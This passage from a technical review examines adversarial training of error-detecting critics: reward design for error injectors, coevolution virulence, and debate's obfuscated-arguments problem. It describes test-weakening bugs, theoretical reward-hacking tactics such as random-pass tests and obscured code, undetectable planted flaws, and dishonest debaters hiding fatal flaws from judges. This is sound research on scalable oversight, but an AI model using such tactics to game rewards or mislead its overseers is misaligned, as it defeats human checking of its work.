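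The critic receives +1 for agreeing with the oracle and −1 for disagreeing. The injector receives +1 for a wrong step that the critic accepts, 0 for one that the critic catches, and −1 for a step that the oracle labels correct.

APRM gives the injector a reward of 0 for a caught error, which protects against harmless changes much better than SPC's −1. Suppose the validator confirms 90% of real errors, as before, and the critic catches 98% of them. Under SPC's rewards, the injector gets more reward from a kind of harmless change than from real errors if the validator confirms that change more than 2% of the time. Under APRM's rewards, the validator would have to confirm it about 48% of the time. The injector can still benefit from harmless changes if it finds a kind that the validator reliably confirms.

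The players take turns training, five updates at a time. Half of the critic's examples are original steps, and the rest come from the current and past injectors. As in SPC, each player is penalized for moving away from its starting behaviour. APRM measures this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the player's old and new output probabilities, and adds a bonus for entropy, meaning variety in the player's outputs. The penalty and the bonus each have a weight of 0.01.

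### The correctness oracle

The oracle first checks that the altered step is a plausible variant of the original. The step must pass four filters:

- it has between half and twice as many tokens as the original
- the two steps' embeddings, numerical summaries of their meaning, have a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.9
- it is not identical to the original
- its normalised edit distance is at most 0.35, where the edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other

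Seven further checks test whether the step is wrong. Two compare it with the original, one using symbolic algebra and one evaluating both steps at test values with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Three look for inconsistent units, theorems applied without their preconditions, and illegal operations such as division by zero. Of the last two, one requires the overlap between the two steps' numbers, names and operators to be between 0.5 and 0.95, and the other requires a variable's role to have changed.

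Under the printed rule, a step counts as incorrect only if all seven checks are positive, so hardly any mistake would qualify. A wrong sum without units cannot have inconsistent units, and most errors break no theorem. The program that Juneja and colleagues ran presumably combines the checks differently, but the printed rule doesn't show how, or what happens when the algebraic check abstains because a step contains no formula. They also don't explain how a program without a language model recognises that a step uses a theorem.

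In a description for a general audience, Juneja and colleagues call the oracle a fast set of automatic mathematical checks that replaces a person or a large AI judge. They say their results are robust to small changes in the thresholds. The calculation above depends on the oracle's false-error rate, which is unknown because they report no human audit of its labels.

### A die problem at three stages

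To show that the injector's errors become subtler, Juneja and colleagues follow one problem through training. In the problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, every odd number on the die doubles, and if it is even, every even number halves. The task is to find the chance that the second roll is a 2.

The first roll is odd with probability 1/3. The faces then become 2, 2, 6, 4, 6 and 8, so the probability of rolling a 2 next is 1/3. The first roll is even with probability 2/3. The faces then become 1, 1, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the probability of rolling a 2 next is 1/6. The answer is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9. The original step that the injector has to alter is just a count of the odd and even faces, which gives the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3.

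At training step 500, the injector writes that the die has three odd numbers, then lists two of them. At step 1,000, it doubles all the faces after an odd roll instead of only the odd ones. At step 3,000, it works out both new dice correctly but takes a plain average of 1/3 and 1/6, which gives 1/4. Every calculation in that step is right, but the average should be weighted because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

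The last version is clearly the most deceptive, but it doesn't seem able to pass the oracle's own filters. One filter limits edits to 35% of the text's length, usually measured on the longer text. The original step has 213 characters and the altered one has 382, so turning one into the other takes at least 169 insertions, or 44% of the longer text. The altered step would probably pass the length filter, since it has about 1.8 times as many words as the original. The version from step 1,000 completely rewords the original and almost certainly exceeds the edit limit too.

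Only the crude miscount stays close to the original wording, and the filters might reject it for being too similar. If they worked as described, they would have rejected the two better errors. Conceptual mistakes tend to need more rewriting than wrong numbers do, so a tight limit on edits also limits how subtle the errors can be. Either the program applied different rules, or the examples aren't representative of the rewarded errors.

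The die problem is also the only evidence that APRM's errors got harder. Juneja and colleagues don't report the critic's accuracy or the injector's win rate at successive stages of training, so their results don't show whether the two kept pace with each other.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Juneja and colleagues also prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. They use a standard theorem about games with finite sets of actions. The actions here are all token sequences up to a maximum length, and a strategy is any probability distribution over them.

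A real model cannot represent every such distribution. In a footnote, Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that no single set of model weights may reach the equilibrium, and that training may not find it even if one does. They do not claim to have found it.

According to a second theorem, training converges to a unique equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning the distance to it shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each update. The theorem applies to optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA), which replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, to damp the cycles that two competing learners can fall into. It assumes that the combined game is strongly monotone, which roughly means the players' joint updates always pull them towards the equilibrium.

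Juneja and colleagues derive this property from the KL and entropy terms, which make each player's objective strongly concave in its own strategy. That inference does not hold in general. Suppose one player chooses *x* to maximise −*x*²/2 + 2*xy* and the other chooses *y* to maximise −*y*²/2 + 2*xy*. Each objective is strongly concave in the player's own choice and the equilibrium is at zero, but each player's best response is double the other's choice, so from almost any starting point the players move away from the equilibrium. The KL and entropy terms must be strong enough to outweigh the interaction between the players, and the paper does not show that a weight of 0.01 is enough.

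The claim that the same terms prevent the injector from collapsing onto a few tricks is also stronger than its proof, which shows only that every possible output keeps some probability. With both weights at 0.01, the ideal solution multiplies the relative odds of two outputs by e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, for each point of difference in their expected reward. An injector at that optimum could still use one trick nearly all the time.

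### Results

Most of the evidence for APRM is indirect because it measures the accuracy of a solver guided by the critic. The solver samples up to five candidates for each step. Juneja and colleagues tested four solvers on five mathematics benchmarks and claim an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, which trains a similar critic on steps gathered through tree search.

The published table does not support that figure. The simple means of its rows are:

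| Solver | ReST-MCTS (%) | APRM (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7 | 83.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3 | 83.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.9 | 81.8 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.0 | 52.9 | 1.8 |

The average gain is 2.3 points, but the printed averages would give 4.6. Much of the difference comes from the ReST-MCTS average for Gemma-3-27B, which the table gives as 72.6%. This may be a misprint for 82.6%. Some of the printed averages match simple means and others don't, possibly because the others weight each benchmark by its number of problems.

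Juneja and colleagues also use that number to argue that critics trained on fixed data lose their value as solvers grow. Their evidence is that ReST-MCTS goes from 1.6 points above tree-of-thought prompting with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma to 7.6 points below it with the 27-billion-parameter one. With simple means, ReST-MCTS is ahead in both cases, by 1.3 and 2.2 points, so the decline disappears.

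The gains are uneven across benchmarks. On MATH500, which resembles the training data, APRM averages 0.9 points below ReST-MCTS. It gains 5.2 points on OlympiadBench and 3.1 on JEEBench, although the text lists 5.3 for JEEBench. Adversarial training may have helped most on unfamiliar problems, but the table gives no error ranges, so the pattern could be noise.

APRM did better in two other tests. Its critic had the highest accuracy, precision and recall on a human-labelled subset of PRM800K. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on MATH500 when this critic supplied part of its training reward, compared with 83.0% using the ReST-MCTS critic and 80.0% using final answers alone.

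Juneja and colleagues ran their ablations with GPT-OSS-20B on three of the benchmarks. The full method averages 84.7%, compared with 80.4% without the entropy bonus, 78.7% without OGDA and 77.9% without either. ReST-MCTS averages 81.3% on the same benchmarks, higher than each ablated version, so APRM's advantage depends on keeping the training stable. None of these runs used a frozen injector, which would have shown how much of the gain came from errors that adapt.

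### The errors APRM still missed

The critic repeatedly accepted steps that applied a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, a solver used Jensen's inequality, which requires a concave function, to show that *a*/(1 + *a*²) + *b*/(1 + *b*²) + *c*/(1 + *c*²) is at most 3/2 for positive numbers that sum to 3. The function *x*/(1 + *x*²) is concave only up to √3, so the argument fails. The conclusion is still true because each term is at most 1/2, so a validator that confirms errors only when the final answer is wrong would miss this one.

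In another case, a solver applied the alternating series test to the sum of (−1)^⌊√*n*⌋/√*n*, whose signs change after ever-longer blocks of terms rather than at every term. In a short comment explaining the error, Juneja and colleagues correctly note that the test does not apply, but they wrongly add that the series converges conditionally. It diverges because the block in which ⌊√*n*⌋ = *k* has 2*k* + 1 terms, each larger than 1/(*k* + 1), so every block moves the running total by more than 1.5.

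Juneja and colleagues suspect that the injector struggles to produce errors of this kind, perhaps because its underlying model is too small. On their project page, they suggest improving either the oracle or the injector's architecture. The oracle alone could explain the gap. If the oracle fails to recognise a missing precondition, the injector receives −1 for writing one and learns to write something else.

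## Rewarding errors that are caught some of the time

SPC and APRM both give the injector its highest reward for errors that the critic never catches, which are also the errors the critic learns least from. For a confirmed error that the critic catches with probability *p* on one attempt, the injector receives an average reward of 1 − *p* in APRM and 1 − 2*p* in SPC.

Under group scoring, the critic learns from an error only if some of its *n* attempts catch the error and others miss it. If each attempt independently catches it with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *p*ⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of a mixed group is 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With four attempts, this chance is 87.5% at *p* = 0.5 but only about 18.5% at *p* = 0.05 or *p* = 0.95. It is zero for an error the critic never catches.

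Very hard errors are still useful if the critic sometimes catches them, but they require more errors or more attempts. At *p* = 0.05 and four attempts, a developer needs five or six errors to get one mixed group. Raising the number of attempts to 16 makes 56% of the groups mixed. A rare catch also carries more weight. With the scoring that Zou and colleagues use, a single right critique among eight gets about +2.6, while each right critique gets +1 when half of them are right.

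SPC doesn't score attempts in groups, so an error that the critic always misses still updates the critic. But the critic learns only that accepting the step was wrong. It gets no example of a critique that found the mistake.

### Disengagement and reduced virulence

Researchers who evolve computer programs met this problem long before language models. In 1990, Hillis tried to evolve short sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. Ordinary evolution gave poor networks, so he also evolved a population of test lists, which scored well when the networks failed to sort them. Cartlidge (2004) recounts in *Rules of Engagement* that the best resulting network needed only one more comparison than the best known network. In this field, the problem-solvers are called "hosts" and the test cases "parasites", so a critic corresponds to a host and an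 injector to a parasite.

Such a contest can stop working through disengagement, which happens when every member of one population beats every opponent it meets. Scores within each population are then identical, so selection can't distinguish better members from worse, and both populations drift at random, often losing what they had gained. Disengagement is more likely when one side has the easier job. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, note that at the start it is easier to find a list that is hard to sort than a sorting method that is hard to defeat. The other side can also have the advantage, as it did in SPC's unbalanced match.

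Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy, reduced virulence, gives the highest fitness to parasites that sometimes lose. A parasite with score *x* has fitness

*f*(*x*, λ) = 2*x*/λ − *x*²/λ²

where λ, the virulence, lies between 0.5 and 1. The same formula can be written as 1 − (1 − *x*/λ)², which shows that fitness peaks at *x* = λ. At λ = 1 it rises all the way to *x* = 1, so parasites keep the same ranking as if only wins counted. At λ = 0.75, a parasite with a perfect score has a fitness of 0.89. At λ = 0.5 it has a fitness of zero, the same as a parasite that never wins.

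Cartlidge and Bullock calculate each parasite's score by dividing its wins by those of the most successful parasite in its generation, rather than by its number of contests. If the most successful parasite wins 40% of its contests and λ is 0.75, the formula favours a win rate of 30%. In *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe the formula as favouring parasites that win exactly half their contests when λ is 0.5. The two versions agree only when the best parasite wins all its contests.

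Cartlidge and Bullock tested the idea in a simple game. Each player was a string of 100 bits, all zeros at the start, and the string with more ones won. Two populations of 25, hosts and parasites, evolved against each other, with each player meeting five random opponents. To give the parasites an advantage, the researchers set each mutated bit to one 75% of the time for parasites and 50% of the time for hosts.

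In a typical run with λ = 1, the populations disengaged twice, the second time for about 250 generations. The parasites drifted back towards 75 ones and the hosts towards 50. The researchers repeated the run with the same random seed but switched to λ = 0.75 at generation 250, and the second disengagement did not happen. With λ = 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout, and both evolved further than they would have alone.

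These runs are illustrations from a toy problem, but Cartlidge's thesis reports that reduced virulence also worked in complex domains and outperformed the only known competitors. In the toy problem, larger populations and more opponents per player also made disengagement less likely. Similarly, giving a critic more attempts at each error helps because at least one outcome is then more likely to differ from the rest.

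As virulence (λ) fell, the populations tended to settle into a well-matched but mediocre state, so Cartlidge and Bullock concluded that reaching the best solutions takes stronger pressure. The right virulence may also change during a run, so *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) adjusts it continuously. According to Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, virulence falls when the population's average score is above a target and rises when it is below. A target of 0.56 worked in several domains.

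Reduced virulence can prevent disengagement, but the formula alone cannot end complete disengagement, because if every parasite wins every contest, all have *x* = 1 and the same fitness. An injector trained with group scoring has the same problem. If the critic misses every error the injector writes, a reward for intermediate difficulty gives them all the same value, which leaves the injector nothing to learn from.

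### Reward curves for language models

Most of the language-model versions train a model that writes problems against one that solves them. In these systems, *p* is the solver's success rate, which plays the same role as the critic's detection rate.

A simple reward is *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of an outcome that is right with probability *p* and wrong otherwise. It peaks at *p* = ½. *Absolute Zero* (2025), which trains one model to write coding tasks and solve them, uses a learnability reward of 1 − *p*, or zero if the solver always or never gets the task right. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, which falls linearly on either side of ½. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues) uses exp(−(*p*(1 − *p*) − 0.25)²/0.02), a smooth curve with the same peak.

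The table gives each reward at several success rates, assuming exact measurement. It multiplies *p*(1 − *p*) by four so that the peak is 1.

| Success rate *p* | Plain fooling, 1 − *p* | 4*p*(1 − *p*) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
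| 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Absolute Zero's reward differs from a reward for simply fooling the solver only when the solver never succeeds, so it still favours very hard tasks. The other three curves treat tasks that are too hard the same as tasks that are too easy. Liu and colleagues say their curve gives better guidance near its peak than R-Zero's does, but their curve is almost flat there. At a 30% success rate it still gives 0.92, compared with 0.60 for R-Zero, so in practice it may tolerate tasks that moderately miss the ideal difficulty.

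Liu and colleagues compared the rewards by training a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and averaging its scores on eleven reasoning benchmarks. Their own reward gave 44.9% and R-Zero's gave 43.6%. A threshold reward, which is 1 for any question with mixed results in eight attempts and 0 otherwise, gave 41.4%. On average, the threshold reward equals the mixed-group probability, which is already 90% at a success rate of 25%, so the question-writer gains little additional reward by moving closer to one half.

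They list 40.7% for Absolute Zero's reward. That row matches the figures they give elsewhere for the complete Absolute Zero method on all eleven benchmarks. The complete method writes coding tasks and uses no documents, so the row probably doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. They also give no error ranges, so the 1.3-point difference between the R-Zero and SPICE rewards could be due to chance.

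A success rate also depends on what counts as success. SPICE takes each correct answer from a document that the solver can't see. R-Zero has no answer key, so the solver answers each question ten times and its most common answer counts as right. A question with two defensible answers can earn the maximum reward because the solver may give each one half the time.

Huang and colleagues limit the damage by training the solver only on questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one. Removing this filter lowered the average on general reasoning tests from 31.2% to 26.7%. Even with the filter, the accuracy of the majority answers used as labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, as judged by GPT-4o, while the questions became harder. The solver's mathematics average peaked at 49.1% in the third round and dropped to 46.5% in the fourth. Huang and colleagues see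 the falling label accuracy as a potential bottleneck, though they do not show that it caused the drop in the solver's average.

*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticises R-Zero's reward on similar grounds. The reward measures how uncertain the solver is, which poorly predicts whether a problem would improve the solver's use of tools.

### Self-play SWE-RL: planting and repairing bugs

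Self-play SWE-RL applies an intermediate-difficulty reward to an error injector. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues train a single 32-billion-parameter model to both plant bugs in real software and repair them. The model starts from a version of Meta's Code World Model that has not had reinforcement learning.

In the injector role, the model receives a software project with its dependencies installed but no instructions for testing it. The model has to work out how to run the tests. It then submits the bug, a list of test files, a script that runs them, a program that reads the results, and a second change that weakens or deletes tests so that the bug escapes notice. Automatic checks run the code and accept the submission only if:

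- the test files exist in the original project and include every file that the injector weakened
- the results program reliably reports which tests passed
- enough tests pass on the original code
- the bug changes a minimum number of files and breaks a minimum number of passing tests
- weakening the tests makes some of the failing ones pass
- restoring any one of the changed files repairs at least one failing test

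In the solver role, the model sees the damaged project and the reverse of the test-weakening change, which shows what the repaired code must do. Wei and colleagues delete the project's version history so that the solver can't look up the original code. They also restore the original test files before judging a repair, so tampering with the tests doesn't help. The solver usually makes eight attempts, each earning +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. A failed repair can become a new bug for the solver to fix, but this is done only once.

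The injector receives −1 if its bug fails the checks and −0.8 if the solver always or never repairs it. Otherwise it receives 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is therefore 0.775 when one attempt in eight succeeds and −0.575 when seven do.

### The best difficulty for the injector

The injector can at best control *p*, the underlying chance that an attempt succeeds, so it can't reliably produce the smallest solve rate above zero, which this reward seems to favour. If *p* is tiny, all eight attempts will usually fail and the bug will earn −0.8.

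The best value of *p* follows from the expected reward. The average of *s* over many groups is *p*, so without any special cases the expected reward would be 1 − 1.8*p*. The formula already gives −0.8 when every attempt succeeds. When every attempt fails, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, it gives 1 instead of −0.8, so the correction is −1.8(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The expected reward is

1 − 1.8[*p* + (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

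This is highest where *p* + (1 − *p*)ⁿ is lowest. Setting the derivative, 1 − *n*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, to zero gives

*p*\* = 1 − *n*^(−1/(*n* − 1))

The optimal solve rate is about 0.37 for four attempts, 0.26 for eight and 0.17 for sixteen. Extra attempts make at least one success more likely, so the injector can write harder bugs. Reducing the number of attempts to save computation therefore also trains the injector to write easier bugs.

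Wei and colleagues put the optimum for eight attempts at "around 0.2" in their appendix. The exact value is slightly higher, but the difference hardly matters because the curve is so flat there, with an expected reward of 0.34 at *p* = 0.2 and 0.37 at the peak. The size of the penalty doesn't affect the optimum. For valid bugs, this reward is Absolute Zero's multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so both peak at the same difficulty. The penalty mainly affects how the reward for a badly calibrated bug compares with the reward for an invalid one.

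Eight attempts also measure *p* poorly. All eight fail on a bug at the optimum about 9% of the time, and the bug then earns −0.8. A nearly unsolvable bug with *p* = 0.05 is solved at least once about 34% of the time, and it then usually earns 0.775, about twice the average for a bug at the optimum.

### Gains from Self-play SWE-RL

Training raised the model's resolution rate on real software issues by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and by 7.8 points on the public set of SWE-Bench Pro (731 tasks). The model also stayed ahead of one trained on the same projects with human-written or human-curated issue descriptions and tests. Wei and colleagues give a typical standard error of about 2 points for comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, so the gain there is much larger than noise would explain.

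The difficulty reward contributed little to this. Wei and colleagues also trained a version whose injector received +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, regardless of the solve rate. It did almost as well, and they call the advantage of solve-rate feedback "largely negligible". They suspect that the injector can learn too little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. They argue that bugs of the wrong difficulty slow the solver's learning but don't harm the solver.

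The instructions to the injector made a clearer difference. When simply asked to introduce bugs, the injector tended to make trivial one-line edits, such as changing a variable's value from 0 to 1, and the solver improved least. The solver improved more when the injector was asked to remove substantial pieces of code, and most when those requests were mixed with requests to undo past changes from the project's history. All three versions improved the solver, but rewarding intermediate difficulty apparently did not lead the injector to produce inventive bugs when given the plain request.

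Wei and colleagues also trained a model only to repair a fixed stock of bugs, which were the valid, solvable and distinct ones from earlier self-play runs. It did worse than the model that kept planting new bugs. A model trained only to plant bugs became worse at repair. The researchers conclude that sustained improvement needs a changing supply of bugs.

The comparison with the fixed stock mixes two effects. In full self-play, one set of weights learns from both roles, and planting a bug is practice at finding tests and understanding code. The repair-only model got neither that practice nor new bugs. A frozen injector paired with a solver trained only on repair would have separated the two effects better.

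The shared weights may also explain why the difficulty reward mattered so little. The injector and solver are the same model, so the injector changes whenever the solver learns, even without solve-rate feedback. SPC's injector and critic are separate models, so an improvement in one doesn't carry over to the other.

### How an injector could exploit the reward

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues describe theoretical strategies with which a very capable injector could earn the best reward while teaching the solver nothing. They do not report seeing these strategies in training.

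The injector's most direct strategy is to write a test that passes at random with probability *p*\*, which keeps the solve rate at the injector's optimum whatever the solver does. A rule against random tests wouldn't be enough, because the test could compute a number from the solver's code and pass or fail based on that number, so different repairs would still get unpredictable results. If the tests are fixed, the injector could hide random failures in the program itself and make the code too obscure for the solver to find them.

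An injector with fewer options could still concentrate on one narrow skill. If the solver finds long multiplication difficult, the injector can lengthen the numbers until the success rate is right, then lengthen them again whenever the solver improves. It could also chain several moderately hard problems together. If the solver gets each of four independent problems right 70% of the time, it gets all four right 24% of the time, which is close to the optimum for eight attempts. In both cases the solve rate looks ideal even though the solver practices very few skills.

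R-Zero tries to avoid such narrowness by reducing the reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Removing that penalty lowered its mathematics average from 49.1% to 45.8%. Wei and colleagues recommend using large, varied collections of real software and keeping the injector close to its original instructions. They also recommend stopping self-play before the injector learns its best strategy, which is hard to reconcile with the goal of an injector that keeps improving.

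### Lucky guesses in error detection

A solver can hardly ever repair a bug by luck, because a random change almost never passes the tests. If the tests are sound, a bug the solver can't fix has a solve rate near zero and earns a penalty. A critic that only has to say whether a solution contains an error can easily be right by luck.

A critic that flags half of all solutions at random will flag half of those with errors that no reader could detect. In the jacket problem, an injector could use a 9% tax rate where a table that the critic can't see gives 10%. Over eight attempts, the critic would flag the solution about four times. R-Zero's reward would then average about 0.73 after allowing for chance variation, which is as much as any genuine error could earn. The random test that Wei and colleagues describe exploits the same weakness, since its middling success rate also has nothing to do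 with skill.

Nothing in the critic's reasoning distinguishes the attempts that scored from those that didn't, even though its results would also look informative because more than 99% of such groups contain both. Training on the undetectable error makes the critic more likely to flag an error, and training on a correct solution that looks the same makes it less likely to. If the two are equally common, the effects cancel on average and leave only noise.

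The problem also arises with a more careful critic. A critic that flags 15% of correct solutions will also flag about 15% of undetectable errors. With eight attempts and the Self-play SWE-RL reward, the injector then receives an average reward of 0.24 for an undetectable error, but −0.26 for an error that the critic catches 70% of the time. The reward therefore favors undetectable errors.

### Subtracting false alarms

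One remedy is to replace *p* in the reward with *p* − *f*, where *f* is the critic's false-alarm rate. For an undetectable error the two rates are equal, so the difference is zero. A curve that peaks at a difference of one half would then reward errors that the critic actually detects some of the time, and an injector could no longer gain reward from a critic that guesses.

Critics may falsely flag some solutions more often than others. If developers subtract one overall average false-alarm rate, the injector can earn reward by placing undetectable errors in solutions that the critic tends to flag anyway. Measuring the false-alarm rate *f* on the original version of each solution prevents this.

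Even then, a critic that recognises the injector's writing style would flag the altered version more often than the original, even if it didn't find the error. A harmless edit to the same step, like those Pahwa and colleagues have their injector write, is a fairer comparison. But an injector that writes the harmless edit could make it unusually bland to lower *f*, so its reward shouldn't depend on an edit it controls.

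Comparing two noisy rates also takes more attempts than estimating one. Suppose the critic flags half of everything and makes eight attempts at each version. An undetectable error will then show a difference of at least 25 percentage points by chance about 23% of the time. With 32 attempts at each version, this falls to about 3%, but the developer has to generate four times as many critiques.

### Requiring a location or an explanation

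Developers could instead count a catch only when the critic identifies the faulty step. A critic that flags half of all solutions and chooses a step at random will locate an undetectable error 12.5% of the time in a four-step solution and 2.5% of the time in a twenty-step solution.

This may not be enough for short solutions. With eight attempts and the Self-play SWE-RL reward, an undetectable error with *p* = 0.125 still earns 0.16 on average, more than the 0.09 for a genuine error that the critic catches half the time. Guesses also become more accurate if the injector is predictable, such as when it always changes the last calculation. SPC's critic judges a single given step, so asking it for a location would add nothing.

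An explanation of the error is harder to guess, but it has to be checked. The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT could easily judge whether a critique had found them, but an automatic system needs a grader that compares the critic's explanation with a record of the change. A lenient grader might accept "the tax is wrong", which fits both the error of taxing the full price and the undetectable change to the tax rate.

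A stricter rule would require the corrected step. In the first jacket example, the critic would have to give the tax as 10% of 60, or 6, rather than only flag the 8. This makes detection more like repair, where guesses rarely succeed. It also denies the critic credit for errors it correctly flags but can't fix, so the measured rate understates how many it can detect.

Subtracting false alarms and requiring an explanation both push the measured catch rate for an undetectable error towards zero. A real error slightly beyond the critic's current ability also has a catch rate near zero, so the injector gets about the same reward for either.

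## Telling hard errors from errors no critic can catch

The critic's own catch rate can't distinguish errors it could soon learn to catch from errors no critic could find. How readily an injector writes the second kind depends partly on how much easier errors are to plant than to find.

### Why planting can be easier than finding

An injector that alters a step has the location and original text of that step, while the critic has to find the error. This advantage is small in a short solution, because the critic can recheck every line. It becomes serious when the check needs information the critic doesn't have, like the hidden tax table, or more computation than the critic has available.

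Suppose the injector multiplies two large primes and writes that the product has no prime factor below a limit just above the smaller one. The claim is false by construction, but the critic would have to factor the product to show that, and nobody knows an efficient way to do so. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a machine-learning model can plant flaws in it that no efficient test of its behaviour would reveal.

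### Obfuscated arguments

The same difficulty appears in ordinary reasoning. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments with debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters defend different answers, break their arguments into smaller parts and focus on a disputed claim until a judge can decide it. The hope was that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

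When people served as debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal flaw was very hard to find. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong but not which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

In their simplest example, the question is whether RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, has any prime factors. A quick test shows that it does. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which one could also factor the number. If the opponent challenges one claim anyway, the dishonest debater splits it again, and almost every claim the judge checks turns out to be true.

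Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that rest on factoring. They were more worried by the physics questions they had been studying, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They could apparently build obfuscated arguments for all of them. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to defend almost anything.

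A judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones are long too. Two partly expanded honest arguments already had around 30 claims each, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw, or if the argument would survive a few flaws. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 steps at random finds an error only 2% of the time.

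An injector that edits one line of a short solution doesn't create errors that no critic can catch, since the error's location is known and the critic can read every line. But an injector that writes long arguments and is rewarded for missed errors could learn to make errors that no critic can locate. Counting a catch only when the critic locates the error helps against lucky guesses, but in this case a critic might correctly judge the conclusion to be wrong and still get no credit because it can't identify the faulty step.

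### Estimating doubt instead of locating the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem with new rules for debate. One player, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim to split further and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. A human judges the last and smallest claim. The prover gains by being right about which way the estimates are off, so the estimator doesn't need to find the flaw.

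Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will usually pick a true one, for which the estimate is only ten percentage points too low, so the prover gains little. In code review, the estimator is like a reviewer who suspects a bug but can't find it. The reviewer reports low confidence, and the programmer must supply enough tests to justify higher confidence.

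Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a *stable* argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that for every dishonest prover, there is an estimator that uses comparable computation and keeps the prover's average gain low. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

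A mathematical solution is much less stable. If all *q* steps must be right, an error in any one of them can overturn the conclusion, so ρ = *q*. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1) after *d* levels of splitting. When ρ = *q*, that is no larger than the chance of finding one flaw by picking claims at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

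The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists, not how to train one, because the proof's procedure for building it needs the correct answers along the way. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability.

The protocol changes the critic's task more than it solves the problem. A critic that reports justified doubt can resist an obfuscated argument, but it will also reject correct work whose support is fragile. In the usual contest, the critic reads a finished solution, and no one can supply more evidence when it is unsure.

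### Why drift is not inevitable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training may naturally end in obfuscation in some settings, because human debaters arrived at it unprompted. Several features of critic training make that outcome less likely.

The injector and critic often start from the same model, so if the injector can explain why its change is wrong, the critic probably has the same knowledge. The critic's main disadvantage is that it isn't told where the error is. This fits SPC, in which the injector was too weak rather than too strong. The injector may start making errors that the critic cannot catch if its training teaches it things that the critic's training does not.

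Some validators also limit the risk of producing errors that no critic can catch. If a test fails on the altered program, the error can be exposed with little compute, and a critic that can run the same test can find it. But a validator that compares the final answer with a secret answer key can confirm errors that the critic has no way to find, such as the error in the tax rate when the critic can't see the table.

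Self-play SWE-RL penalizes the injector for errors that no attempt catches. This discourages errors that no critic could catch, but it penalizes errors that the critic was about to learn to catch just as much.

### What a catch rate of zero leaves open

A few failed attempts are poor evidence that a critic cannot catch an error. If it catches the error 10% of the time, four independent attempts all fail 66% of the time (0.9⁴). At the 95% confidence level, four failures are consistent with any catch rate up to about 53%. Sixteen failures lower that limit to 17%, and a hundred lower it to 3%.

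Running the critic more times can't show whether an error is hard or impossible to catch, because even an exact catch rate of zero describes only the present critic. A subtle error in applying a theorem and a wrong value from a table hidden from the critic can both have a catch rate of zero today, but training could raise the rate only for the theorem error.

### Measuring the gap to a reference critic

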